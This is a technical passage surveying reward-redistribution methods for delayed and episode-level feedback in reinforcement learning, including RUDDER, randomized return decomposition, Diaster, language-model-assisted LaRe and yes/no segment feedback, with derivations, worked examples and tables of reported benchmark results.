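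To fix this, RUDDER feeds the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of the full states. While an agent carries a key, its state includes a "key" entry, but the change in that entry is non-zero only when the agent picks up the key. The network has to store that event to predict the total later, and its prediction changes when it does so. In theory, this requires the changes to be statistically independent of each other, which is hard to meet in a real task. For instance, an agent can open the door only after it has taken the key.

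The LSTM also makes the differences more accurate. A feedforward network would estimate the total separately from each state, so small errors would look like changes in the expected total. An LSTM keeps its stored information by default, so consecutive predictions tend to share the same errors. If two consecutive predictions are both 0.3 too high, their difference is still correct. Other ways to divide a prediction among the steps, such as integrated gradients, use information from later in the episode and tend to produce noisier rewards.

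### Why the best policies stay the same

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every trajectory also has the same expected total in both. RUDDER's correction ensures strict return-equivalence.

The proof is short. A policy's value is the average of the totals over all trajectories, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce them:

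$$V^\pi = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}[G \mid \tau].$$

The probability $P^\pi(\tau)$ depends only on the policy and the environment's transitions, and redistribution changes neither. The expected total $\mathbb{E}[G \mid \tau]$ stays the same because redistribution only moves reward within the trajectory. So every policy keeps its value, and the best policies are the same in both processes.

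This argument doesn't depend on the network being accurate. It holds even for a redistribution that puts the reward in the wrong places, as long as the sums are right. It also covers potential shaping, once we subtract a suitable constant from the potential. The argument therefore shows that redistribution won't make the agent learn the wrong task, but not that the agent will learn any faster.

It also requires undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 500 to the start raises its discounted value from about 0.007 to 1, which could easily change the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 throughout.

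### Optimal redistribution

RUDDER calls a redistribution optimal if the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is zero after every state and action. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

For a task whose only reward comes at the end, they prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is the change in action value under the current policy:

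$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the action value in the original task. No reward arrives before the end of that task, so the value of the current action is just the average value of whatever comes next:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t].$$

The expected change from one step to the next is therefore zero, and the expected sum of all later changes is also zero. A perfect predictor has $g_t = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so the differences between its successive predictions are optimal.

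In the key-to-door task, the agent again has a 50 per cent chance of taking the key and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of opening the door. Its expected total is therefore 0.4 before it reaches the key and 0.8 after it takes the key.

| Episode | Before the key | At the key | At the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and opens the door | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Takes the key but fails at the door | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
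| Leaves the key | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

After the agent takes the key, its expected future reward is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. A learner can learn that the key is worth taking by averaging the rewards at the key, and noise from what happens at the door no longer matters.

More generally, averaging the redistributed rewards for an action gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t \mid s_t,a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - \psi^\pi(s_t),$$

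where $\psi^\pi(s_t)$ is the average action value at the preceding step, over all the ways of reaching $s_t$. It doesn't depend on the action taken in $s_t$, so it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. This also deals with luck. An agent that lands in a good state by chance gets a higher redistributed reward, but on average the bonus is the same whichever action it takes there.

If the predictor is imperfect, some expected future reward remains, so a learner that uses only immediate rewards can rank actions wrongly, even though the best policies haven't changed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest estimating that future reward with TD learning and adding it to the immediate reward.

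### No hidden step rewards to recover

An optimal redistributed reward usually depends on history. For example, an action whose value is 0.5 gets a reward of +0.3 if the previous action's value was 0.2, but −0.4 if it was 0.9. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that in general no Markov reward can make expected future rewards zero. They therefore use what they call sequence-Markov decision processes, in which the transitions are Markov but the rewards need not be.

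RUDDER and least-squares regression measure different things. Suppose the robot on dirt and grass follows trajectory 1 (total 3) half the time and trajectory 2 (total 2) otherwise, and both begin with the same dirt step. An accurate network predicts 2.5 after that step, then 3 or 2 where the paths separate. RUDDER therefore gives the first step 2.5, the separating step +0.5 or −0.5, and every other step 0. Reaching the target also gets 0, although the evaluator values it at 10, because this robot always reaches it. If the robot always followed trajectory 1, the first step would get 3 and every later step 0.

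These rewards measure each step's credit for the total, so they don't reveal the penalty for driving on grass. But they are valid even if the evaluator never assigned values to individual steps, as may be the case for a judge who rates a whole drive from 1 to 10.

### The artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to be hard for other methods. In one of them, The Choice, described earlier, only the first action affects the expected reward. The agent then moves at random through states that raise or lower the final reward, which obscures the difference between the two options. Unlike Q-learning and Monte Carlo, RUDDER hardly slows down as the delay grows.

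| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

The numbers are the mean episodes needed to solve the task over 100 trials. RUDDER probably outperforms Monte Carlo here because the source of the noise is visible. The network can learn how much each random visit adds to the total and assign that amount to the visit, which leaves the first action with a reward that has fairly little noise. If the noise came from an evaluator's mood instead, the network would have no observed event to assign it to.

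The lead over Q-learning grows from 19-fold to 100-fold. The improvement is very large, but the phrase "exponentially faster" in the abstract of *RUDDER* overstates it, because Q-learning's slowdown on this task isn't exponential.

In another task, Trace-Back, the agent must move up and then right in its first two moves. This gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed between 1,000 and 1,200 episodes, Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000, and the best of nine variants of reward shaping needed about 36,000. The shaping methods used potentials derived from RUDDER's own redistribution, so they had similar information about which moves mattered, but they were held back because they also kept the original delayed reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo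 out of this comparison and acknowledge that it solves the task very fast, so RUDDER's large lead is only over methods that pass reward information backward.

In the third main task, the agent moves through a grid that contains a time bomb. It earns small immediate rewards for running away from the bomb. It earns more on average by defusing the bomb first, but the reward for defusing comes only at the end and only half the time. RUDDER was faster than Q-learning, Monte Carlo and Monte Carlo tree search (which plans by simulating many continuations) at every delay tested.

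### Atari games

The larger test used 52 Atari games. The baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. RUDDER ran on top of PPO, with settings tuned for the baseline. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game.

The agent needs updates before a game ends, so RUDDER could not wait for the final correction here and had to use the plain differences between predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added a different safeguard, a quality score for the predictor. They scaled totals to lie between −10 and 10, and the score falls from 1 to 0 as the error in the predictor's last prediction grows from 0 to 2. PPO then trained the agent on a mixture of redistributed and original rewards, weighted by this score. With an error of 0.5, for example, the redistributed rewards had a weight of 75 per cent.

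Averaged over training, PPO with RUDDER scored higher in 32 games and the baseline in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER was ahead in 29 games, behind in 21 and level in two. That is a modest improvement overall, and the results for individual games vary enormously:

| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
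| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Asteroids | 310,505 | 154,479 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The first four rows are the games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues singled out for their delayed rewards, and RUDDER improved the score in all of them. In Bowling, the reward arrives only after the turn is over, and RUDDER moved it to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded the submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen, which earns no points in the game. This is good evidence that RUDDER works as designed, although four games with three seeds each is a small sample. The last three rows are evidence against using it everywhere. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, since training the LSTM takes extra time.

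### Where RUDDER goes wrong

Most of the failures that Arjona-Medina and colleagues found in Atari came from the LSTM. It learned slowly in Breakout, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and produced spurious rewards in Hero. In Double Dunk, explaining away recurred despite the precautions. LSTMs also perform poorly on very long sequences, so the Atari version cut games into chunks of about 500 steps. When a chunk ended before the game did, it used PPO's value estimate for the rest of the total. This is an awkward compromise, because the method was meant to avoid relying on such estimates of the future.

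A second weakness is that the right redistribution depends on the policy that collects the data. Suppose the agent in the key-to-door task still opens doors only 10 per cent of the time. Taking the key then raises its expected total by just 0.05, compared with 0.4 once it opens 80 per cent of them. A predictor trained on the early episodes will give too little reward for taking the key later on, so RUDDER has to keep retraining it. RUDDER also skews the training data by storing episodes with surprising totals in a buffer and replaying them more often. This helps the network learn about rare events, but its predictions then partly reflect unusual episodes from past policies. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the learning process converges under standard assumptions, but say it is difficult to prove that it converges to an optimal policy.

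RUDDER's most basic problem is that success can be rare. If every episode scores zero, the correct prediction is zero at every step, and there is no reward to redistribute. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for how hard its rewards are to find, the agent scored 0 with and without RUDDER. The method includes a "safe exploration" phase, in which the agent tries varied actions while avoiding those to which its policy assigns very low probability, but this wasn't enough. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggested filling the buffer with episodes from human experts.

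Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) developed that suggestion in *Align-RUDDER* for cases with only a few demonstrations. They use multiple sequence alignment, a method biologists use to line up related genes or proteins and find their shared parts. Three demonstrations of the same task might contain different detours but all include gathering wood, making a tool and then digging. The alignment matches these shared events, and a profile model built from it guides the redistribution. An LSTM would need many examples to learn the same pattern.

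Patil and colleagues report that this method beats competing methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and few demonstrations. On a Minecraft task that requires a long chain of steps to obtain a diamond, their agent succeeded, "though not frequently". The method addresses the problem of rare success, but it needs demonstrations from someone who already knows how to do the task, and those demonstrations have to share a recognizable sequence of events. An evaluator who can only score episodes can't provide them.

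### RUDDER as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use RUDDER as a baseline. Selvakumar (2026) re-implemented it in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* for a watch-repair task in which one decision at the start determines the total 50 steps later. Over 20 random seeds, RUDDER needed a mean of 3,327 episodes to learn the right decision, with individual runs ranging from 1,603 to 10,936. This is close to its original results on The Choice, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues based on a similar watch-repair story, so the basic result seems to replicate.

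Selvakumar's own method needed a mean of 1,532 episodes. It runs a statistical test of which parts of the state the agent's actions affect, then credits only the decisions that change those parts. This is close to ideal in a small, fully visible task with one decision that matters, and an LSTM that has to learn the same thing from totals starts at a disadvantage. The result shows that RUDDER is an inefficient choice when such a test is possible. It is weak evidence about tasks with camera images or long chains of decisions, where the test would be much harder to run. Also, the formula Selvakumar gives for RUDDER has no final correction, so the rewards add up to the predicted total rather than the actual one, and the equivalence guarantee holds only approximately.

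Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, also move reward without changing the total, but they replace the learned predictor with a language model. They ask the model which earlier events explain a reward and how strongly, then divide the reward in proportion. If the model gives two events weights of 0.6 and 0.2, a reward of 10 becomes 7.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. They can repeat this for the events that explain those events, and so on.

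This avoids the need for many scored episodes, because the language model already knows facts such as that a pickaxe requires wood. But the method's weights aren't estimates of changes in action value, so expected future rewards aren't guaranteed to be zero. Corcoll and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a survival game, with all rewards for technological achievements moved to the end of the episode. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it scored about twice as much as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model, while plain PPO barely learned. They didn't run RUDDER in this test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement a well-trained return predictor could have achieved.

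## Spreading the total evenly, and randomized return decomposition

RUDDER depends on a network that predicts totals well, and that network caused most of its failures in Atari games. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid the problem by training no reward network at all. Their method, uniform redistribution, gives every step of an episode an equal share of the total. A state-action pair that occurs in many episodes gets the average of its shares. Up to a constant factor, its redistributed reward is therefore the average total of the trajectories that contain it:

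$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ G(\tau) \mid (s,a) \in \tau \right].$$

### Equal shares for every step

After each episode, the learner adds the episode's total to a list for every state-action pair that occurred in it. It rescales the totals so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1, then trains the agent with any standard algorithm, using each pair's average as its reward. When states are continuous, the same pair almost never occurs twice, so each step gets the rescaled total of its own episode. The network that estimates action values then does the averaging, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

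Gangwani and colleagues call this credit assignment "non-committal" because it doesn't identify which steps mattered. If one policy collects all the data and no episode visits the same state twice, the averages still rank the actions in each state exactly as $Q$ does, for the same reason that Lancewicki and Mansour's whole-episode losses do.

The averages are less reliable for comparing different states, or when the learner treats different situations as the same, as the robot's learner does with all dirt. Its three totals were 3, 2 and −5. Dirt occurs in all three trajectories, so its average is 0, while grass and the target occur only in the first two and average 2.5. Grass looks better than dirt because the only failed crossing happened to be all dirt, but grass's real reward is −3 and dirt's is −1. Least squares found the right values from the same three trajectories.

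New episodes can correct such mistakes. If the robot tries a crossing with five grass steps and reaches the target, the total is −5 and the average for grass falls to 0. Gangwani and colleagues rely on this process, and argue that the averages only need to be accurate where the agent is likely to go. They tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid where the only reward, given after 150 steps, was minus the agent's distance from a goal. After 15,000 episodes, the redistributed rewards pointed the right way along the diagonal from start to goal, but were still imprecise in two corners that the agent doesn't need to visit. The agent also learned faster than one that used the final reward directly.

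### Predicting the total from a few steps

Least squares is less practical for long episodes because the learner has to run the network on every step to compare the sum of its predicted rewards with the total. Episodes in the standard tests have up to 1,000 steps, while neural networks usually train on batches of a few hundred. Randomized return decomposition (RRD), the method of Ren and colleagues, draws a random sample of $K$ of the episode's $T$ steps, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the sum by $T/K$. Training then pushes this scaled sum toward the total. By default $K$ is 64, so a batch of 256 steps covers four episodes.

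Sampling also changes what the network learns. Write $\hat r_t$ for the network's reward at step $t$, $\hat G$ for the sum over all steps, and $X$ for the scaled sum over a random sample $I$:

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r_t, \qquad X = \frac{T}{K} \sum_{t \in I} \hat r_t.$$

Every step is equally likely to be in the sample, so $X$ equals $\hat G$ on average. To find the average loss, add and subtract $\hat G$ inside the square:

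$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[(G - X)^2\right] = (G - \hat G)^2 + 2(G - \hat G)\,\mathbb{E}_I[\hat G - X] + \mathbb{E}_I\left[(\hat G - X)^2\right].$$

The middle term is zero because $X$ averages to $\hat G$, and the last term is the variance of $X$. Since $X$ is $T$ times the mean of $K$ values drawn without replacement, the standard formula for that mean's variance gives

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[(G - X)^2\right] = (G - \hat G)^2 + T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat r_t) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right),$$

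where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_t)$ is the variance of the step rewards within the episode. The loss is the ordinary regression loss plus a penalty on uneven rewards.

For example, an episode of four steps might have a total of 4. The step rewards (0, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both add up to it, so ordinary regression can't choose between them. The variance of the uneven rewards is 3, which gives these penalties:

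| Step rewards | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 48 | 16 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For $K=2$, half of all possible pairs include the last step and predict 8, and the other half predict 0. Every prediction is wrong by 4, so the average squared error is 16. With even rewards, any sample predicts exactly 4.

At $K=T$ the penalty disappears and RRD becomes ordinary least squares. At $K=1$ RRD predicts the total from a single step, and the best reward estimate for that step is the average of $G/T$ over the episodes that contain it. This is uniform redistribution, so values of $K$ between 1 and $T$ interpolate between the two methods. Any $K$ below $T$ adds a preference for even rewards to the assumption that rewards sum to the total.

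### When evenness misleads

If the data don't determine the step rewards, a preference for even ones is a reasonable way to choose. But the penalty stays in the loss even when the data do determine them. Suppose half of all episodes consist of four ordinary steps and have a total of 0. The other half have three ordinary steps and one special step, and a total of 4. An ordinary step is clearly worth 0 and a special one 4, and least squares finds these values exactly. Minimizing the RRD loss gives different answers:

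| Setting | Ordinary step | Special step |
|---|---|---|
| $T=4$, $K=4$ | 0 | 4 |
| $T=4$, $K=2$ | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| $T=4$, $K=1$ | 0.43 | 1 |
| $T=1{,}000$, $K=64$ | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The last row uses the default $K$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, of which at most one is special. The special step gets about 3 per cent of its real value, and the predicted totals of the two kinds of episode are 2.07 and 1.93 instead of 4 and 0. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because the penalty applies to all of them. The special step still has the highest reward, so an agent could in principle learn to seek it out, but ordinary errors in the network could easily hide such a small difference. RRD is therefore a poor choice when one decision determines the outcome, as in the key-to-door task.

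It suits tasks in which every step contributes a similar amount. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, provide some evidence about which tasks these might be. They measured how strongly the reward at one step correlates with the reward at the next in standard simulated tasks:

| Task | Correlation between successive rewards |
|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup (a humanoid gets up off the ground) | 0.97 |
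| Hopper (a one-legged robot hops forward) | 0.92 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot walks) | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot runs) | 0.54 |
| Reacher (an arm moves to a target) | 0.01 |
| LunarLander (a spacecraft lands) | −0.13 |

A high correlation between rewards from one step to the next makes it more plausible that rewards are even across the episode, but doesn't guarantee it. A reward that climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over an episode is highly correlated in this way, but RRD would still penalize it heavily, because the penalty depends on how much the reward varies over the whole episode.

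A running robot's speed changes little from one moment to the next, so rewards that depend only on its current speed would also be correlated over time. These correlations therefore don't show a problem with methods that make each reward depend only on the current state and action, although Xiao and Jiao read them that way. Their own method gives each step a reward distribution whose mean and standard deviation also depend only on the current state and action. For each step, it subtracts sampled rewards for all the other steps from the total, and training makes the remainder likely under that step's distribution. If every standard deviation is fixed at 1 and the sampling noise is removed, this reduces to least squares. Xiao and Jiao report faster learning and better policies on simulated robots and similar tasks. The method adds an estimate of uncertainty, but the step rewards still have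 to sum to the total.

### The MuJoCo tests

Most comparisons of these methods use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and give only the total reward at the end of each episode. Gangwani and colleagues tested how delaying rewards affects soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous control. On two of the robots, they withheld the rewards for a number of steps and then gave them all at once. SAC performed worse as the delay increased.

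Ren and colleagues ran RRD on top of SAC and compared it with four other methods:

- uniform redistribution
- RUDDER
- GASIL, which rewards the agent for imitating its own best past episodes
- LIRPG, which learns an extra reward by measuring how it affects the agent's final score

Ren and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and plotted learning curves instead of tabulating final scores. RRD generally learned faster than the others and ended with better policies, while uniform redistribution usually levelled off lower. The published SAC settings for uniform redistribution differed from the standard ones, so they also ran it with the standard settings. This helped in some tasks but didn't close the gap overall. They attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting totals over long episodes and to its need for fresh data from the current policy, whereas SAC gets much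 of its efficiency from reusing old data.

They also checked the learned rewards by comparing them with the distance the robot covered in each step, since the robot should move forward in these tasks. The two correlated closely over 1,000 sampled steps, which is better evidence that the method recovered the reward than a high score would be.

Ren and colleagues also compared RRD with a version that removes the preference for even rewards. This version estimates the variance penalty from each sample and subtracts it, which leaves the ordinary regression loss on average. It did worse than RRD in most tasks, so the preference seems to help here, as we would expect for robots that receive a little reward with every stride. However, subtracting an estimated penalty may also make training noisier, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of removing the preference.

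The tests used $K$ values of 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Fairly large values generally did better, but beyond a certain point the gains were marginal in most tasks. Only HalfCheetah, whose episodes are the longest on average because they never end early, clearly benefited from the larger values. These diminishing gains fit the formula for the penalty. With 1,000 steps, the weight on the variance falls from 1 at $K=1$ to about 0.12 at $K=8$ and 0.015 at $K=64$, so most of the reduction comes at small $K$. All runs used batches of 256 steps, though, so a larger $K$ also meant fewer episodes per batch. The best $K$ in these tests therefore balances a weaker penalty against a smaller variety of episodes.

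RRD also worked in Atari games with rewards withheld until the end of the episode, which can exceed 20,000 steps in Pong. It beat all the other methods in three of four games. Uniform redistribution won in the fourth, Road Runner, possibly because it doesn't need a reward network that can interpret images.

None of these experiments can test the sum assumption. In every task, the experimenters computed the total by adding up the simulator's step rewards, so step rewards that sum to the total are guaranteed to exist. The totals are also exact, whereas a human judge might score the same episode differently on another day. The experiments show how well a method finds useful step rewards when the assumption holds, but they give no reason to believe that a passenger's rating of a whole drive is a sum of ratings for each moment. Lin and colleagues write that the assumption holds "in most cases",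 but their test tasks can't support that claim either.

### Scoring the two halves of an episode

Lin and colleagues look for a middle way between predicting the total from the whole sequence, as RUDDER does, and giving every step a separate reward. Their method, Diaster, cuts each episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network to score the two parts so that the scores add up to the total:

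$$\hat R(\tau_{0:c}) + \hat R(\tau_{c:T}) \approx G(\tau).$$

Here $\tau_{0:c}$ is the part before the cut at step $c$ and $\tau_{c:T}$ is the part after it. The reward for a step is how much the step changes the score of the episode so far, $\hat R(\tau_{0:t+1}) - \hat R(\tau_{0:t})$. This change can depend on everything that happened earlier, so a second network learns its average for each state and action, and the agent trains on those averages.

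The score of a part doesn't have to be a sum over its steps, so the network can recognize sequences. But the scores aren't unique. As long as the last action before a cut determines the next state, potential shaping works here too. We can raise the score of every part that ends in a certain state, lower the score of every part that starts there by the same amount, and still match all the totals.

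Lin and colleagues show that errors in the scores of early parts do little harm. Suppose that the network predicts the totals of whole episodes correctly and that the second network has learned the right averages for the current policy. The action values computed from the redistributed rewards are then

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \delta(s),$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the average gap between the reward that the agent really earned before reaching $s$ and the score that the network gave that part. Since $\delta$ depends only on the state, the ranking of actions stays the same.

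Diaster beat RUDDER in all seven episodic MuJoCo tasks, each run with five random seeds. It also learned faster than RRD and uniform redistribution in most tasks, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its lead isn't overwhelming. The exception was HumanoidStandup, where it was slightly behind both. That task has the highest correlation between successive rewards in Xiao and Jiao's measurements, so the other two methods' preference for even rewards may have helped them there. This is only a guess, because Diaster didn't fall behind them in Hopper or Swimmer, whose correlations are also above 0.9.

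Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network is trained only to predict the total, and nothing in the training favors a sensible division of it. With a cut after every step, the method becomes ordinary least squares. Both extremes did poorly in all four tasks tested, and one or five cuts worked best. Removing the second network also made the results worse in all four tasks, because the agent then had to learn from rewards that depend on history.

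### Letting a language model choose the inputs

RRD and Diaster divide the total differently, but both learn only from totals and trajectories. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, also use a description of the task. They give a language model (GPT-4o) the goal and the meaning of each number in the robot's state, and ask it to write a short program that computes a few factors relevant to performance. For HumanoidStandup, one program returned the torso's height and orientation, several measures of steady movement, and the effort in the joints. They then train a small network to turn these factors into a reward for each step, fitting it to the totals by least squares as before.

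The language model replaces a long list of inputs with a short one. A state in HumanoidStandup has 376 numbers, and the programs reduced them to 5.6 factors on average. The factors' correlation with the hidden step reward averaged 0.49, compared with 0.20 for the original numbers. A reward network with fewer inputs also has fewer ways to explain the totals. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to find a hidden button that opens a door. A light switch is easier to reach, so the agent also switches on the light in many of its early successes, and a reward network may reward the light by mistake. A program that leaves out the light prevents this mistake, but a program could also leave out something that matters. Qu and colleagues prove a smaller regret bound than that of Efroni and colleagues, but only if the factors contain everything the true reward depends on.

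In the two MuJoCo tasks where this was measured, only 40 per cent of the programs GPT-4o wrote ran at first. The method, called LaRe, therefore asks the model for five programs, has it combine them into one, and sends back any error messages until the combined program runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably need fewer attempts.

In four MuJoCo tasks, LaRe beat least squares, uniform redistribution, RRD and Diaster. Its step rewards were also much closer to the hidden ones:

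| Mean error in the step reward | LaRe | Least squares | RRD without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.7 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

These are large improvements, but LaRe has information that the other methods lack. The prompt for HumanoidStandup asks the model to make the robot stand up, keep it standing and avoid excessive torque, and Qu and colleagues note that the hidden reward also covers height and safe control. The language model may even have seen the simulator's reward code in its training data. To rule out familiarity, Qu and colleagues invented a task in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again beat the other methods, so memorization is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. The comparison is still unequal, because the prompt describes the goal. LaRe is best understood as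 combining two kinds of evidence about the reward, the totals and a written description.

The language model's knowledge and the totals both contribute to LaRe's performance. When the language model wrote the whole reward function and nothing was fitted to the totals, the agent did worse than with LaRe. When Qu and colleagues used the totals only to decide whether each factor should count for or against the agent, the agent still did better than one trained on the end-of-episode total.

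In some tasks, agents trained with LaRe outperformed agents trained on the real step rewards. Qu and colleagues suggest that the programs include useful factors, such as stability, that the real reward leaves out. If so, the best reward for training differs from the reward the evaluator uses.

Qu and colleagues also ran one test in which the feedback isn't a sum. At the end of the episode, they gave the HalfCheetah robot a yes/no signal for whether it had travelled more than 500 units. LaRe again outperformed the other methods, measured by how far the robot got. The test violates the sum assumption only mildly, because the signal depends on distance travelled, which is itself a sum over steps. A robot that covers more ground at every step is still more likely to pass the threshold, so a method that spreads credit over all forward movement can succeed even though its model of the feedback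 is wrong.

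## Feedback on segments, and yes/no labels

A total measures how good an episode was, while a yes/no label records only whether it was good enough. Labels are often easier to collect. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes, where it's hard to write a reward for each movement but easy to check whether the clothes are folded. An evaluator can also judge an episode in parts, such as each intersection of a drive. How much this extra work helps depends heavily on whether the evaluator gives each part a total or a label.

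### One label per episode

Chatterji and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of $d$ known features $\phi(\tau)$ and assume that the label is "yes" with probability

$$P(y = 1 \mid \tau) = \mu(w^\top \phi(\tau)), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The learner doesn't know the weights $w$. The sigmoid function $\mu$ turns a score into the probability of a "yes". A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, a score of 2 gives 88 per cent and a score of 5 gives 99.3 per cent.

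If the features record which state-action pair occurred at each step, the score is a sum of step rewards. The features can also describe the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot ever dropped a shirt. The model therefore doesn't require a Markov reward, but somebody has to choose features that capture what the evaluator cares about.

The goal is to get as many "yes" labels as possible, so the best action can depend on the past even if the score is a sum. Suppose an agent reaches its last decision with a score of +3 or −3. It can stop there or gamble, which adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. At +3, stopping gives a 95 per cent chance of a "yes" and gambling gives 75 per cent. At −3, stopping gives 5 per cent and gambling gives 25 per cent. The agent should therefore stop at +3 and gamble at −3, although its situation is otherwise the same.

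The algorithm is optimistic, like the first one that Efroni and colleagues proposed for totals. Before each episode, it estimates the weights by logistic regression on all past labels, with a ridge penalty. It then scores every possible trajectory by

$$\mu(\hat w^\top \phi(\tau)) + \sqrt{\kappa}\, \beta \sqrt{\phi(\tau)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(\tau)},$$

capped at 1. The matrix $\Sigma$ records the features of past trajectories, so the second term is large for unfamiliar ones. The factor $\beta$ grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. Because the transitions are also unknown, the algorithm adds a bonus for each state-action pair that the agent has seldom tried, and it follows the policy with the highest expected result.

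The constant $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have in the task. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 but 0.00005 at a score of 10. Near 10, trajectories with quite different scores therefore get nearly identical labels. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, $\kappa$ is roughly $e^B$.

Over $K$ episodes, the regret is at most of order

$$\left[ H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,(d^3 + B^{3/2}) \right] \sqrt K,$$

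leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. The regret therefore grows at most with $\sqrt K$, as it does with totals. Efroni and colleagues had left open whether an algorithm could learn from non-linear feedback of this kind, and this result settles the question for the logistic model.

The constants are too large for the bound to be a practical guarantee. With 9 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, a separate feature for each state-action pair at each step gives $d = 4{,}500$, and $d^{3.5}$ alone is about six trillion. The learner can lose at most one "yes" per episode, so the bound is no tighter than that trivial limit until the learner has run far more episodes than is feasible.

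The optimistic policy is also hard to compute, since it may depend on the whole history. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for features that add up over the steps, if some policy can explore every direction in feature space. Its planner tracks the running score, rounded to a grid, so it can handle decisions like the gamble above. In episode $t$ the algorithm follows a purely exploratory policy with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which comes to about 15,000 of the first million episodes. This exploration raises the regret from order $\sqrt K$ to order $K^{2/3}$.

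In their one experiment, Chatterji and colleagues trained an agent with REINFORCE, not with either of their own algorithms. The agent moved on a 10-by-15 grid for 30 steps and got a reward of 1 if it spent the last three steps at or next to a goal. It learned a good policy on average over 40 runs. This shows that a standard method can learn from one label per episode in a small task, but not how their own algorithms would perform.

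### Sums and labels on parts of an episode

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. The learner gets one signal per segment, so $m = 1$ gives one signal per episode and $m = H$ gives one per step. Under sum feedback, the signal is the segment's total reward, with independent noise at every step. Under binary feedback, the signal is "yes" with probability $\mu(x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the segment's expected step rewards.

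Their goal also differs from that of Chatterji and colleagues. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the step rewards rather than the number of "yes" labels, which serve only as evidence about those rewards. Under this goal, stopping and gambling are equally good in the example above. Planning is also much easier, because the best policy doesn't need to depend on earlier steps.

A small calculation shows how differently $m$ affects the two kinds of feedback. We compare two policies over ten-step episodes, one earning 1 per step and the other 0.9. Under sum feedback, we assume the noise at each step has variance 1. The table gives the number of episodes of each policy needed to detect the difference at two standard errors.

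| Feedback | 1 segment | 2 segments | 5 segments | 10 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Yes/no label | 111,000 | 1,900 | 350 | 400 |

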